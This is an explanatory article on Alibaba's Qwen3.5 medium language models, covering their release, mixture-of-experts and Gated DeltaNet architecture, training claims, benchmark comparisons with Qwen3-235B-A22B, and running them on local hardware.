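# Alibaba's Qwen3.5 medium models and running them on local hardware

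## The release and the ideas needed to follow it

Qwen3.5 is a family of AI models released in February and March 2026 by the Qwen team at Alibaba Cloud, the computing arm of the Chinese company Alibaba. They are large language models, which produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time, and they accept images and video as well as text. Anyone may download most of them and run them on their own hardware. Alibaba launched the four mid-sized models together as its "medium" series. It presented them as close in ability to much larger models, and said three were efficient enough to run outside a data centre. Newer Qwen models have since replaced them, most recently Qwen4-35B-A3B. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reported its release on 4 December.

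The Qwen team released the Qwen3.5 family in three steps. It published the flagship, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, on 16 February and promised more sizes (Qwen, 2026). The medium series followed on 24 February, and four small models, with between 0.8 and 9 billion parameters, came out on 2 March. The small models run on standard laptops, according to *Qwen3.5 Small tops mobile-sized open models*. *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks* reports that Lin Junyang, the team's technical lead, resigned soon after their release.

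Some accounts date the medium series' release a day later, to 25 February, probably because of the time difference with China. They include Zhang and Xing's *Alibaba Expands Qwen Open Source Push with Three New Mid-Size Models* and GMT8 Press (2026), which carried an English version of Alibaba's announcement.

### The four medium models

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Design | Native context window | Inputs | Licence | Where to get it |
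|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | Dense | 262,144 tokens | Text, images, video | Apache 2.0 | Download from Hugging Face or ModelScope |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | Mixture of experts | 262,144 tokens | Text, images, video | Apache 2.0 | Download from Hugging Face or ModelScope |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 10 billion | Mixture of experts | 262,144 tokens | Text, images, video | Apache 2.0 | Download from Hugging Face or ModelScope |
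| Qwen3.5-Flash | As 35B-A3B | As 35B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 1 million tokens by default | Text, images, video | Proprietary | Alibaba Cloud Model Studio only |

The figures for the 27B come from its model card, the page Qwen published with the weights, which gives the model's design, scores and instructions. The figures for the 35B-A3B come from *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B*, the hosting company DeepInfra's copy of Qwen's card for that model. The figures for the largest of the four come from NVIDIA's *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B* (2026). Hugging Face and ModelScope are public libraries of model files, and Qwen recommends ModelScope to people who cannot reach Hugging Face.

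Alibaba describes Qwen3.5-Flash as the hosted version of the 35B-A3B, meaning that it runs on the company's servers and customers send it text over the internet and pay by the amount of text. It has a longer default context window and some built-in tools. The flagship also has a hosted version, which Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* introduced as Qwen3.5-Plus.

Qwen applies the Apache licence to its open-weight models, and Flash is not among them. The Decoder's *Alibaba's open Qwen 3.5 takes aim at GPT-5 mini* incorrectly described all four models as available under that licence. VentureBeat correctly noted that the fourth model appeared to be proprietary.

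### Parameters, tokens and the names

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. They start out more or less random, and training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the model's predictions. The finished model's abilities depend on these values and on the fixed plan by which the software multiplies and adds them. A "35B" model has 35 billion parameters.

In a name such as "35B-A3B", the first figure is the total number of parameters, and the second, after the A for "activated", is the number used to process each token. Both figures are rounded. The 35B-A3B uses about 9% of its parameters for each token, the 122B-A10B about 8%, and the flagship 397B-A17B about 4%. A model with no A in its name, such as the 27B, uses all its parameters for every token.

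A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one. Qwen3.5 has a fixed vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens. A common English word is often a single token, while a rare one breaks into several. The model produces its answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the active parameters, so the industry measures speed in tokens per second and sets prices per million tokens.

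The context window is the number of tokens, input and output together, that a model can handle at once. All three downloadable models have a native window of 262,144 tokens, meaning that this size needs no special settings. At the usual estimate of three quarters of an English word per token, that is nearly 200,000 words, or about two full-length novels. Qwen gives instructions for extending the window to 1,010,000 tokens, but warns that the common method may worsen results on shorter texts.

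### Dense models and mixtures of experts

The 27B is a dense model, which means it uses all its parameters for every token. The 35B-A3B and the 122B-A10B are mixtures of experts (MoE). In an MoE model, a small component called the router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts, and the rest stay idle for that token. The 35B-A3B has 256 experts in each layer and uses nine for each token. The word "expert" is a little misleading, since nobody assigns the sub-networks subjects such as law or chemistry, and any division of labour among them emerges in training.

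The two designs make different demands on a computer. Processing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter. That comes to about 54 billion operations for the 27B and only 6 billion for the 35B-A3B, a ninth as many. Memory is another matter. The router may call on any expert for the next token, so the computer has to keep all 35 billion parameters within quick reach, and the 35B-A3B therefore takes up more room than the 27B even though it does far less work. (This estimate leaves out the cost of looking back over earlier text, which depends on the models' internal design.)

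Quantization stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, which saves memory but introduces some rounding error. At 16 bits, the 35B-A3B takes about 70 gigabytes, while a 4-bit version from AxionML, a developer of ready-made quantized models, takes about 20.

### Thinking mode

All the Qwen3.5 medium models use thinking mode by default, which means they write out their reasoning before answering. The reasoning appears between two markers, so software can hide it or show it separately. A developer can turn thinking mode off with a setting to get only the answer.

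Written reasoning tends to help with problems that take several steps, such as mathematics and programming. But it is made of tokens like any other text, so it takes time, occupies the context window, and costs money on a service that charges by the token. Qwen's example code allows up to 81,920 tokens of output for a request in thinking mode and 32,768 for one without it. Qwen advises users who are short of memory to keep a context window of at least 128,000 tokens if they can, "to preserve thinking capabilities".

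### Open weights

A model's weights are its parameters, and a model has open weights when anyone may download and run them. The Apache 2.0 licence also lets people modify the model, pass it on and build commercial products with it. Alibaba also published a "base" version of the 35B-A3B. In *Qwen3.5 Medium Models*, Marie (2026) presumes that this version has had only light training after the first, general stage, which would make it easier for others to adapt.

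Open weights reveal less than open-source software in the older sense, which lets users inspect everything that went into the program. Alibaba has not disclosed the data it used to train these models. NVIDIA's page for the 122B-A10B lists the type of training data, how the developer collected it and how the developer labelled it all as "Undisclosed". Outsiders can therefore run, measure and alter the model, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what data went into it.

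### What a benchmark score is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. On most benchmarks, the score is the percentage of tasks a model gets right. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, so one more correct answer raises the score by about half a percentage point. In SWE-bench Verified, a model must fix real bugs from software projects, and it succeeds when its fix passes the project's tests. A few benchmarks use other scales. The score for CodeForces, a programming contest site, is a rating like a chess player's and runs into the thousands.

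A benchmark score depends on the test conditions as well as the model. On BabyVision, a set of visual puzzles, Qwen reports 38.4 for the 35B-A3B when the model can write and run small programs as it works, and 29.6 when it cannot. Scores also depend on the wording of the prompt, the length of reasoning the tester allows and, for web-search tasks, what happens when the collected pages no longer fit in the context window. Qwen describes many of these choices in notes under its tables. It used its own set of problems for CodeForces, so that score is hard to compare with those from other laboratories.

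It also matters who ran the tests, because Alibaba chose which benchmark scores to print on the model cards. This is normal practice in the industry and no sign of bad faith, but it is why measurements by outsiders are useful as separate evidence.

### Why run a model at home

Most people use AI models through a website or an app, and the model runs in a company's data centre. Running a model on one's own machine is more trouble and usually means settling for a smaller one. The most common reason to do it is probably privacy. A hospital, law firm or government office may hold documents that it must not send to another company, especially one in another country. With a local model, the text stays on the organisation's own machines. VentureBeat emphasised this in its report on the launch, pointing to large document collections that a company could analyse inside its own firewall.

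Running a model locally can also cost less for someone who processes a lot of text and keeps the machine busy, because the owner pays for hardware and electricity but nothing per token. For occasional use, a cheap hosted model may well cost less. When Alibaba launched the flagship, it emphasised cost, arguing that cost, not capability, holds most teams back from turning a demonstration into a product.

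Downloading a model also gives users more control over it. A company that hosts a model can change it, raise the price or withdraw it, but a downloaded copy stays the same unless its owner changes it. The owner can train it further on private data, choose every setting and repeat an experiment a year later with exactly the same model. It also works without an internet connection, such as on a ship or during an outage.

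Free software makes all this practical for non-specialists. The tools Qwen lists as supporting Qwen3.5 include llama.cpp, which runs models on a wide range of ordinary computers, and MLX, which runs them on Apple's chips.

### What Alibaba claimed at the launch

Alibaba's boldest claim, in the version that GMT8 Press carried, was that the performance of the 35B-A3B "has surpassed" that of Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507, a model from the company's previous generation (2507 stands for July 2025). The older model has about seven times as many parameters, both total and active. Alibaba said the 35B-A3B had also surpassed Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, a sister model of the same size for images and video. It said the result proved that progress comes from architecture, data quality and reinforcement learning "rather than simply stacking parameters". In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training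 process strengthens whatever led to success.

Alibaba made a more modest claim for the 122B-A10B and the 27B, saying that they "further narrow the gap between medium models and cutting-edge models", above all in what GMT8 Press translates as "complex intelligent tasks". The Decoder's translation, "complex agent scenarios", is surely closer to the meaning. An agent here is a model that works through a job in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.

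Zhang and Xing relayed reports that the Qwen3.5 medium models did significantly better than GPT-5-mini, the smaller and cheaper version of OpenAI's GPT-5, across multiple benchmarks. VentureBeat wrote that they beat both GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier.

According to VentureBeat, the 35B-A3B can handle a context of more than one million tokens on a consumer graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory. The 27B supports more than 800,000 tokens, and the 122B-A10B supports more than one million on a server card with 80 gigabytes.

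All of this depends on quantization. Marie, who writes a newsletter about running AI on a budget, noted the day after the release that the three open models were too large for consumer cards at full precision, and expected them to become practical once quantized. According to the launch claim, accuracy remains "near-lossless" with both the weights and the KV cache stored at 4 bits. The KV cache is the stored record of earlier tokens, and it grows with the length of the text.

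## How the three open models are built

All three open models share a design that Qwen first tried in Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model from September 2025. Alibaba Cloud's announcement of that model, *Qwen3-Next*, said the team would refine the design into Qwen3.5.

Every layer of the Qwen3 models used full attention, which compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Qwen3.5 uses full attention in only one of every four layers. The other three use Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a fixed-size memory. A long text therefore takes much less memory and time than in a conventional model with the same number of layers.

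| | 27B | 35B-A3B | 122B-A10B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 64 | 40 | 48 |
| Groups of four layers | 16 | 10 | 12 |
| Layers with Gated DeltaNet | 48 | 30 | 36 |
| Layers with full attention | 16 | 10 | 12 |
| Numbers in a token's vector | 5,120 | 2,048 | 3,072 |
| Experts in each layer | None | 256 | 256 |
| Experts used for each token | None | 8 routed, 1 shared | 8 routed, 1 shared |

The figures for the 27B come from Qwen's model card, and those for the 35B-A3B come from DeepInfra's copy of the card. NVIDIA lists 48 layers for the 122B-A10B, which makes 12 groups.

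### One token's path

The model first looks up the token in its vocabulary and fetches a list of numbers, or vector, that represents it. In the 35B-A3B this vector has 2,048 numbers. (Qwen enlarged the vocabulary from about 150,000 tokens in Qwen3 and reports a gain of 10 to 60% in the efficiency of encoding and decoding text in most languages.)

The vector then passes through the layers in order. Each layer has two parts. One brings in information from earlier tokens, through either Gated DeltaNet or full attention. The other, the feed-forward network, processes each token separately and contains the experts in the two mixture-of-experts models. Each part adds its result to the vector rather than replacing it, so information from an early layer can remain to the end.

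After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The software uses these scores to pick the next token, then feeds that token back into the model.

### Full attention and its growing record

In a full-attention layer, the model multiplies the token's vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents what to look for in the earlier text, the key is a label that later tokens' queries are matched against, and the value is the information a match retrieves.

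The layer multiplies the query of the current token, number t, with the key of each token i up to and including t. It turns the results into weights and takes the weighted average of the values:

oₜ = Σᵢ wₜᵢ vᵢ, where wₜᵢ = softmax(qₜ · kᵢ / √d)

Here oₜ is the output, and d is the length of the queries and keys, which is 256 in Qwen3.5. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A key that matches the query well gets a large weight, so its value contributes more to the average. The layer does this in several parallel units called heads, each of which can pick out a different kind of connection. The 35B-A3B has 16 query heads in each full-attention layer, but they share two sets of keys and values, which saves memory.

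Processing a later token may require the keys and values of any earlier one, so the software keeps them all in the KV cache. In the 35B-A3B, each token adds two keys and two values of 256 numbers each, or 1,024 numbers, in every full-attention layer. Over the ten such layers, that comes to 10,240 numbers per token. The gigabytes needed depend on how many bits are used for each number. The number of comparisons also grows with each token, and the thousandth token requires a thousand. Doubling the length of a text therefore roughly quadruples the comparisons needed to read all of it.

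### Gated DeltaNet

Linear attention avoids the growing record by keeping a single fixed-size matrix, S. In the simplest version, each token adds the product of its value and its key to the matrix: Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ. Multiplying the matrix by a query returns a blend of the stored values whose keys resemble the query. Its weakness is that it never removes anything from the matrix, so old and new entries mix together.

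Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, combined two earlier remedies. A design called Mamba2 shrinks the whole matrix a little at each token, which clears out old material but weakens every entry equally, including those the model still needs. DeltaNet replaces only the entry stored under the current key. That is more precise, but it gives the model no quick way to clear its memory when the text moves to a new subject. Gated DeltaNet does both:

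**Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ**

- Sₜ is the memory after token t, and Sₜ₋₁ is the memory before it. In Qwen3.5 each memory is a matrix of 128 by 128 numbers.
- kₜ is the token's key, a column of numbers that the layer has scaled to length 1. kₜᵀ is the same key written as a row.
- vₜ is the token's value.
- I is the identity matrix, which leaves anything multiplied by it unchanged.
- αₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory survives. Near 0, it wipes the memory almost clean.
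- βₜ, also between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the new value replaces the old one.

The layer computes αₜ and βₜ from the token's own vector, so how much it forgets and how much it writes depend on the text. To read the memory Sₜ, the layer multiplies it by the query qₜ, which gives the output oₜ = Sₜqₜ.

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), the Qwen team's report on a later model, breaks the same rule into four steps. The layer first shrinks the old memory by a factor of αₜ. It then looks up what the memory now holds under the key kₜ. Next, it subtracts this from the new value vₜ to get an error, which is the "delta" in the name. Finally, it adds the fraction βₜ of that error back under the same key.

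A two-by-two matrix is a large enough memory to show an entry being overwritten. Suppose a text gives the room and time of a meeting. The key (1, 0) stands for the room and (0, 1) for the time. The memory holds the value (4, 0) for the room and (2, 6) for the time. With these keys, the columns of the matrix are the stored values.

The text then announces a new room, so the next token has the key (1, 0) and the value (1, 5). To keep the arithmetic simple, α and β are both exactly 1, the limit of their range:

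```
old memory             S      = [ 4  2 ]
                                [ 0  6 ]

eraser             I − k kᵀ   = [ 0  0 ]
                                [ 0  1 ]

after erasing   S (I − k kᵀ)  = [ 0  2 ]
                                [ 0  6 ]

new entry             v kᵀ    = [ 1  0 ]
                                [ 5  0 ]

new memory                    = [ 1  2 ]
                                [ 5  6 ]
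```

A query for the room now returns (1, 5), the new value, and a query for the time still returns (2, 6). Simple linear attention would have added the new room to the old one and returned (5, 5), which is neither. With less extreme settings, the old room leaves a trace and the time fades slightly:

| | Query for the room | Query for the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | (4, 0) | (2, 6) |
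| Simple linear attention | (5, 5) | (2, 6) |
| Gated DeltaNet, α = 1 and β = 1 | (1, 5) | (2, 6) |
| Gated DeltaNet, α = 0.9 and β = 0.8 | (1.52, 4) | (1.8, 5.4) |

Gated DeltaNet layers also blend each token's query, key and value with those of its immediate neighbours before writing to memory, which helps with short phrases. In the 35B-A3B, each of these layers has 32 value heads, each with its own memory.

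The rule was originally slow because it handled tokens one after another, while graphics cards are fast only when they do many calculations at once. Yang and colleagues rearranged the arithmetic so that a card can process a whole chunk of text with large matrix multiplications. Without this, training on trillions of tokens would hardly have been practical.

### What a fixed-size memory loses

The two-by-two memory had room for two keys that do not interfere with each other. A third has to overlap with them. Suppose the text now gives the name of the speaker, with the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value (7.2, 2.8). With α and β again at 1, the memory becomes:

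```
[ 4  6 ]
[ 2  2 ]
```

A query for the speaker correctly returns (7.2, 2.8), but storing this third fact has damaged the other two. A query for the room returns (4, 2) instead of (1, 5), and a query for the time returns (6, 2) instead of (2, 6). Full attention would have kept all three facts separate.

Yang and colleagues call these "memory collisions". A memory can hold at most as many keys without interference as the length of a key, which is 128 for each memory in Qwen3.5. The model has many memories and learns to choose its keys well, but a text of 200,000 tokens still contains far more than they can reproduce exactly.

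In exchange, the Gated DeltaNet layers save a lot of memory. The 30 in the 35B-A3B store about 15.7 million numbers in total, whether the text has ten tokens or 200,000. The KV cache of the model's ten full-attention layers grows by 10,240 numbers per token, so it passes that total after 1,536 tokens, or about three pages of English.

Yang and colleagues measured the loss on small models with 1.3 billion parameters each, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens. They hid a fact in a longer text and asked each model to repeat it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

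| Hidden fact and surrounding text | DeltaNet | Mamba2 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey in repetitive filler, 8,000 tokens | 98.8 | 30.4 | 91.8 |
| Number in real essays, 4,000 tokens | 18.6 | 56.2 | 92.2 |
| Long random identifier in real essays, 4,000 tokens | 22.4 | 4.6 | 27.6 |

DeltaNet never fades old entries, so it does best with filler, which puts almost nothing else into memory. Real essays fill the memory with other material, so being able to forget helps, and Gated DeltaNet does best of the three. But its score for finding a number in essays fell from 92.2 to 29.6 when the text doubled to 8,000 tokens. The models had trained on texts of only 4,000 tokens, which may explain part of the drop.

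On six tests of finding information in real documents, a model using only Gated DeltaNet averaged 30.6%, while one with full attention averaged 37.0%. On one test, they scored 23.7% and 52.2%. A model that alternated Gated DeltaNet with attention over the most recent 2,000 tokens averaged 39.0%. The documents were no longer than 2,000 tokens, so its attention layers could in effect cover the whole document.

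### Why one layer in four keeps full attention

These results suggest that the Gated DeltaNet layers process most of the text with little computation, while a few full-attention layers retrieve exact details. According to Alibaba Cloud, the Qwen team tried various mixtures for Qwen3-Next and found that three Gated DeltaNet layers to one full-attention layer consistently outperformed either kind alone. Alibaba Cloud did not publish scores for that comparison.

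Qwen published figures nearly a year later in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, which compares three models based on the Qwen3.5 design. Each has 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and was trained on 480 billion tokens. The version with full attention in every layer averaged 49.87 on nine benchmarks. A version that kept full attention in one layer of four, and limited attention in the other layers to the most recent 128 tokens, averaged 51.15. The version with Gated DeltaNet in those other layers averaged 53.81. It scored higher than the full-attention model on every benchmark except EvalPlus, a programming test, where it scored 49.71 and the full-attention model scored 51.01.

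This is good evidence that replacing most of the full attention did no general harm, at least at this size. It is weaker evidence for the exact ratio. Qwen compared one finished model of each kind, included none with Gated DeltaNet alone, and cautioned that the results do not show which component caused each improvement. The nine benchmarks are mostly short questions on general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and programming, so they hardly test recall of details from long texts. Qwen says in the same report that the periodic full attention is particularly important for long texts.

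Qwen kept the combination from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8, according to *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) by LMSYS, the group behind the SGLang software for running models.

### The output gate

The remaining full-attention layers differ from the standard kind in having an output gate. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested more than 30 variants of the idea. Most of the authors work on the Qwen team. The version that worked best multiplies the output of each attention head by a number between 0 and 1:

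Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Y is the head's output, X is the current token's vector as it enters the layer, and W is a learned matrix. The sigmoid function σ maps every number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. If the gate is near 0, the head contributes almost nothing for this token.

The gate solves a problem caused by softmax, which makes each head's attention weights add up to 1. Even when no token is relevant, the weight has to go somewhere, and much of it goes to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers call this an attention sink. The first token received 46.7% of all attention in the model without a gate and 4.8% in the model with one.

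In tests on a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, the gate also lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 6.026 to 5.761. Adding extra experts instead took twice as many new parameters and lowered perplexity only to 5.964. The gate raised the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 58.8 to 60.8, and added less than 2% to the running time.

To find out why the gate works, Qiu and colleagues limited it to values between 0.5 and 1, so that it could no longer shut a head off. Much of the benefit disappeared, with perplexity back up at 5.900, and the attention sink returned, so the ability to shut a head off seems to matter a great deal. They attribute the remaining benefit to the gate making the calculation less linear and so more expressive.

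Two other results are relevant to Qwen3.5. In one set of runs with a high learning rate, meaning large adjustments at each training step, the model with a gate trained normally, while the model without one failed to train at all. Gated models also performed better when the researchers extended their context window from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, the method Qwen recommends for extending Qwen3.5. Before the extension, the gated and ungated models scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens on RULER, a test of finding facts in long texts. After it, the gated model scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens and the ungated model scored 31.7. The researchers say they have no rigorous explanation for this. Their test models also had full attention in every layer, so the gain may differ in size in Qwen3.5.

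Qwen made one more change for long texts. Attention alone ignores word order, so models mark each token's position by rotating parts of its query and key by an angle that depends on the position. Qwen3.5 rotates only 64 of the 256 numbers in each query and key, which Alibaba Cloud says helps the model handle texts longer than those it trained on. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports that when the Qwen team removed the position marks altogether, the model did about as well early in training but later became much more likely to keep writing without stopping.

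### How the router chooses experts

Once the token's vector has picked up information from earlier tokens, it goes to the feed-forward network. In the 27B, this is one large block, all of which is used for every token. It widens the vector from 5,120 numbers to 17,408 and then narrows it again.

In the 35B-A3B, the router scores each of the 256 experts for this token and sends the vector to the eight with the highest scores. The layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores. It also adds the output of a shared expert, which processes every token. The shared expert can learn what nearly all text requires, such as basic grammar, so the others don't each have to learn it. The router chooses experts again in each of the 40 layers.

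Each expert is small, with an inner width of 512 numbers. By a rough count, the experts make up 32 billion of the model's 35 billion parameters, and each token uses 1.1 billion of those. The rest of the 3 billion active parameters are in the attention and Gated DeltaNet parts and in the tables that convert between tokens and vectors.

Early in training, a router can send most tokens to a few experts, so the others learn very little. Developers prevent this with load balancing, which penalizes uneven use. Alibaba Cloud reports that with balancing across the whole training batch, adding more experts steadily improved the model's predictions, even with the same number of experts used per token. Qwen also adjusted the router's starting values so that it didn't favor any expert at the start of training.

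The medium models don't take this lesson as far as Qwen3-Next, which had 512 experts and used 3.7% of its parameters for each token. The 35B-A3B uses about 9%. The flagship also has 512 experts and uses ten of them plus a shared one, according to its model card. Qwen has not explained why it chose 256 experts for the medium models. One plausible reason is memory, since these models were meant for smaller machines.

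### Predicting several tokens at once

On most hardware, reading the parameters from memory takes longer than doing the arithmetic in each pass through the model. Checking four tokens in one pass therefore takes much less time than producing four tokens in four passes.

Multi-token prediction takes advantage of this. Qwen trained a small extra module that predicts the next few tokens, and the main model then checks them all in one pass, a technique known as speculative decoding. The main model keeps the tokens before the first one that doesn't match its own prediction, replaces that one, and the process repeats. Because the main model checks every token, wrong predictions waste some computation but should not make the answer worse.

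vLLM, a project that makes software for running models on servers, highlighted the ability to produce several tokens per step when announcing its support for Qwen3-Next (vLLM, 2025). Qwen's model card for the 27B gives settings for using the module in vLLM and SGLang. The module is optional, so users can run the model without it if their software does not support it.

This saves more time when the text is more predictable. In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, Qwen reports that the later Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with four rounds of guessing and full attention, accepted an average of 3.4 tokens at a time in conversation and 4.3 on mathematics problems. When only one person is using the model, the gain may be smaller for a mixture of experts than for a dense model, because four different tokens can require four different sets of experts, and the computer then has to fetch more parameters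 for each pass.

### Text, images and video together

Each Qwen3.5 model handles both text and images, for which Alibaba's previous generation had separate models. A vision encoder, which has 27 layers in the 122B-A10B according to NVIDIA, turns an image or the frames of a video into vectors like those of text tokens. These vectors then pass through the same layers as the text, so the model can use the same knowledge to answer a question about a photograph as it would for a written one.

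Qwen trained these models on text, images and video together from the start, which it calls early fusion. A common alternative is to add a vision encoder to a finished text model. Early fusion aims to help the model connect words and pictures more deeply without weakening its skill with text. In its model card for the 27B, Qwen credits early fusion with results on a par with Qwen3 and better than Qwen3-VL. But it has not published a comparison of otherwise identical models with and without early fusion, so better data or longer training could explain some or all of the improvement.

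Training on images and text together can also leave one part of the system waiting for another, because the two place different loads on the hardware. Qwen says it divided the work for each differently and overlapped it, which let it train on mixed data at nearly 100% of the speed of training on text alone.

People who only need text can leave out the vision encoder. The 27B's model card lists a vLLM setting that does this and frees memory for a longer KV cache.

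### What Alibaba says about the training

Qwen describes the training most fully in the launch post for the flagship. Some statements in the post apply to Qwen3.5 in general, and others only to the flagship. The 27B's model card repeats a few of these statements.

| Statement | Where Qwen made it |
|---|---|
| Text, images and video trained together | Flagship post and 27B card |
| Mixed training nearly as fast as text-only training | Flagship post and 27B card |
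| Reinforcement learning over very many environments | Flagship post and 27B card |
| More data than Qwen3, with stricter filtering | Flagship post only |
| FP8 arithmetic halves the memory for intermediate results and speeds up training by more than 10% | Flagship post only |
| Matches the base version of Qwen3-Max, which has over a trillion parameters | Flagship post, about the 397B only |
| Generates text 3.5 times as fast as Qwen3-235B-A22B at 32,000 tokens and 7.2 times as fast at 256,000 | Flagship post, about the 397B only |

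The 27B's model card lists "Gated Delta Networks combined with sparse Mixture-of-Experts" among the highlights, although the 27B has no experts. Qwen evidently wrote that passage for the whole family, so it is weak evidence about how the team trained any one model.

Qwen says that it trained Qwen3.5 on many more tokens of combined text and images than it used for Qwen3, and that it added material in Chinese, English and other languages, as well as in science and reasoning. It gives no total for Qwen3.5 beyond "tens of trillions of tokens", while Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion. It does not describe the filters or say how much text they removed.

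For most of the heavy arithmetic in training, Qwen used FP8, which stores each number in 8 bits, half the usual 16. This saves memory and time, but rounding errors can build up over a long run and spoil the training. Qwen monitored the run and kept 16 bits for the layers most sensitive to rounding. Training this way does not mean that the finished models lose nothing when a user compresses them to 4 bits.

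After the general training came reinforcement learning (RL) in environments, which are settings where the model can attempt a task and receive a score, such as a software project with tests or a simulated shop with customers to serve. Qwen attributes most of the improvement over Qwen3 at this stage to using "virtually all RL tasks and environments we could conceive", and to making them harder and more varied instead of aiming at particular benchmarks. Its evidence is a chart of the model's average rank on five agent benchmarks as the number of environments grew. The chart doesn't show how large the improvement was, because a rank only shows how a model places against others.

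The scale is also unclear. Qwen refers to "million-agent environments" in the card, and says in the flagship post that the system can accommodate "million-scale agent scaffolds and environments". Either phrase could mean a million different tasks or a million copies of far fewer tasks running at once. Qwen says that its reinforcement learning system supports Qwen3.5 models of all sizes and that optimisations make it run three to five times as fast. It does not say how much of this training each medium model received.

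The flagship's speed advantage over Qwen3-235B-A22B grows with the length of the text, as expected when only 15 of its 60 layers use full attention. But the speed figures are for total output on Alibaba's servers, from a model with 17 billion active parameters. They cannot predict how fast the 27B or the 35B-A3B will run on a home computer, where the hardware and software are quite different.

### The missing technical report

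In February 2026, Qwen promised further results in an "upcoming technical report", but no general report on Qwen3.5 appears to have come out by early December. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (November 2026) cites a technical report for Qwen3 but only the launch post for Qwen3.5. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers a related model that is not one of the medium models.

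Some details of Qwen3.5 come from Qwen's descriptions of newer work, which use it as the baseline. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports that Qwen trained the Qwen3.5 design with AdamW, a standard method for adjusting parameters. In a stress test on a model with 25 billion parameters, the Qwen3.5 design with AdamW had 4.3 sudden jumps in error per 10,000 training steps at twice the best learning rate, and 183 at four times the best rate. The newer design, trained with a newer method, had none at four times the best rate. The test deliberately exaggerates the strain, and Qwen says it had already trained the older design successfully at full scale.

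## Qwen3.5-35B-A3B against Qwen3-235B-A22B

Alibaba's own scores mostly support its claim that the 35B-A3B surpasses Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 6.7 times as many parameters. The newer model does better on 20 of the 30 text benchmarks that have scores for both, and on 37 of 45 image and video benchmarks. Its largest gains are in following instructions, using tools and reasoning about images. It is slightly behind in factual knowledge and further behind on some programming tests.

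### The older model

Qwen3-235B-A22B was the largest model in the Qwen3 family, which Alibaba released in April 2025. According to the Qwen team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), it has 94 layers, each with 128 experts and no shared expert. In each layer, the router picks eight experts per token. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up about 470 gigabytes, compared with about 70 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

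Qwen trained the older model on 36 trillion tokens of text in 119 languages. The first stage used about 30 trillion tokens covering language and general knowledge. The second used another 5 trillion that contained more science, programming and reasoning, and a shorter final stage used long documents. Earlier Qwen models generated some of the training text, including textbooks, questions with answers, and code.

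Qwen3-235B-A22B handles only text. For images and video, Alibaba released a separate model, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, described in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The Qwen team attached a vision encoder to a Qwen3 language model and trained the combination on about 2.2 trillion more tokens. The combined model was a little weaker than the text-only model on some knowledge tests. For example, without written reasoning, it scored 74.3 on the science questions of GPQA, against 77.5 for the text-only model. Users who wanted the best results on both text and images therefore needed two models of 235 billion parameters, while the 35B-A3B handles both.

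### Which version Alibaba compared

The original Qwen3-235B-A22B could answer with or without thinking. In July 2025 Alibaba replaced it with two models, both with 2507 in their names. The Instruct version never writes out its reasoning, according to Qwen, and the Thinking version always does. The table on the Qwen3.5 model card has a column labelled only "Qwen3-235B-A22B", but its scores identify the version:

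| Benchmark | Original, thinking | Instruct-2507 | Thinking-2507 | Column on the Qwen3.5 card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 82.8 | 83.0 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| SuperGPQA | 60.7 | 62.6 | 64.9 | 64.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.1 | 77.5 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
| IFEval | 83.4 | 88.7 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| INCLUDE | 78.7 | 79.5 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| PolyMATH | 54.7 | 50.2 | 60.1 | 60.1 |

The column is for the Thinking version. The comparison is fair because the 35B-A3B also runs in thinking mode by default and the July update was much stronger than the original.

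However, some of the older model's scores seem to come straight from July 2025, including its score on TAU2-Bench, which shows the largest gain in the text results. TAU2-Bench tests a model as a customer service agent for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. In July, Qwen reported 71.9, 58.0 and 45.6 for the Thinking version on the three parts. These average 58.5, the same score as on the Qwen3.5 card. According to a note on that card, Qwen tested all models with Anthropic's proposed corrections to the airline tasks, but Anthropic proposed them in November 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.5, so a score from July cannot include them.

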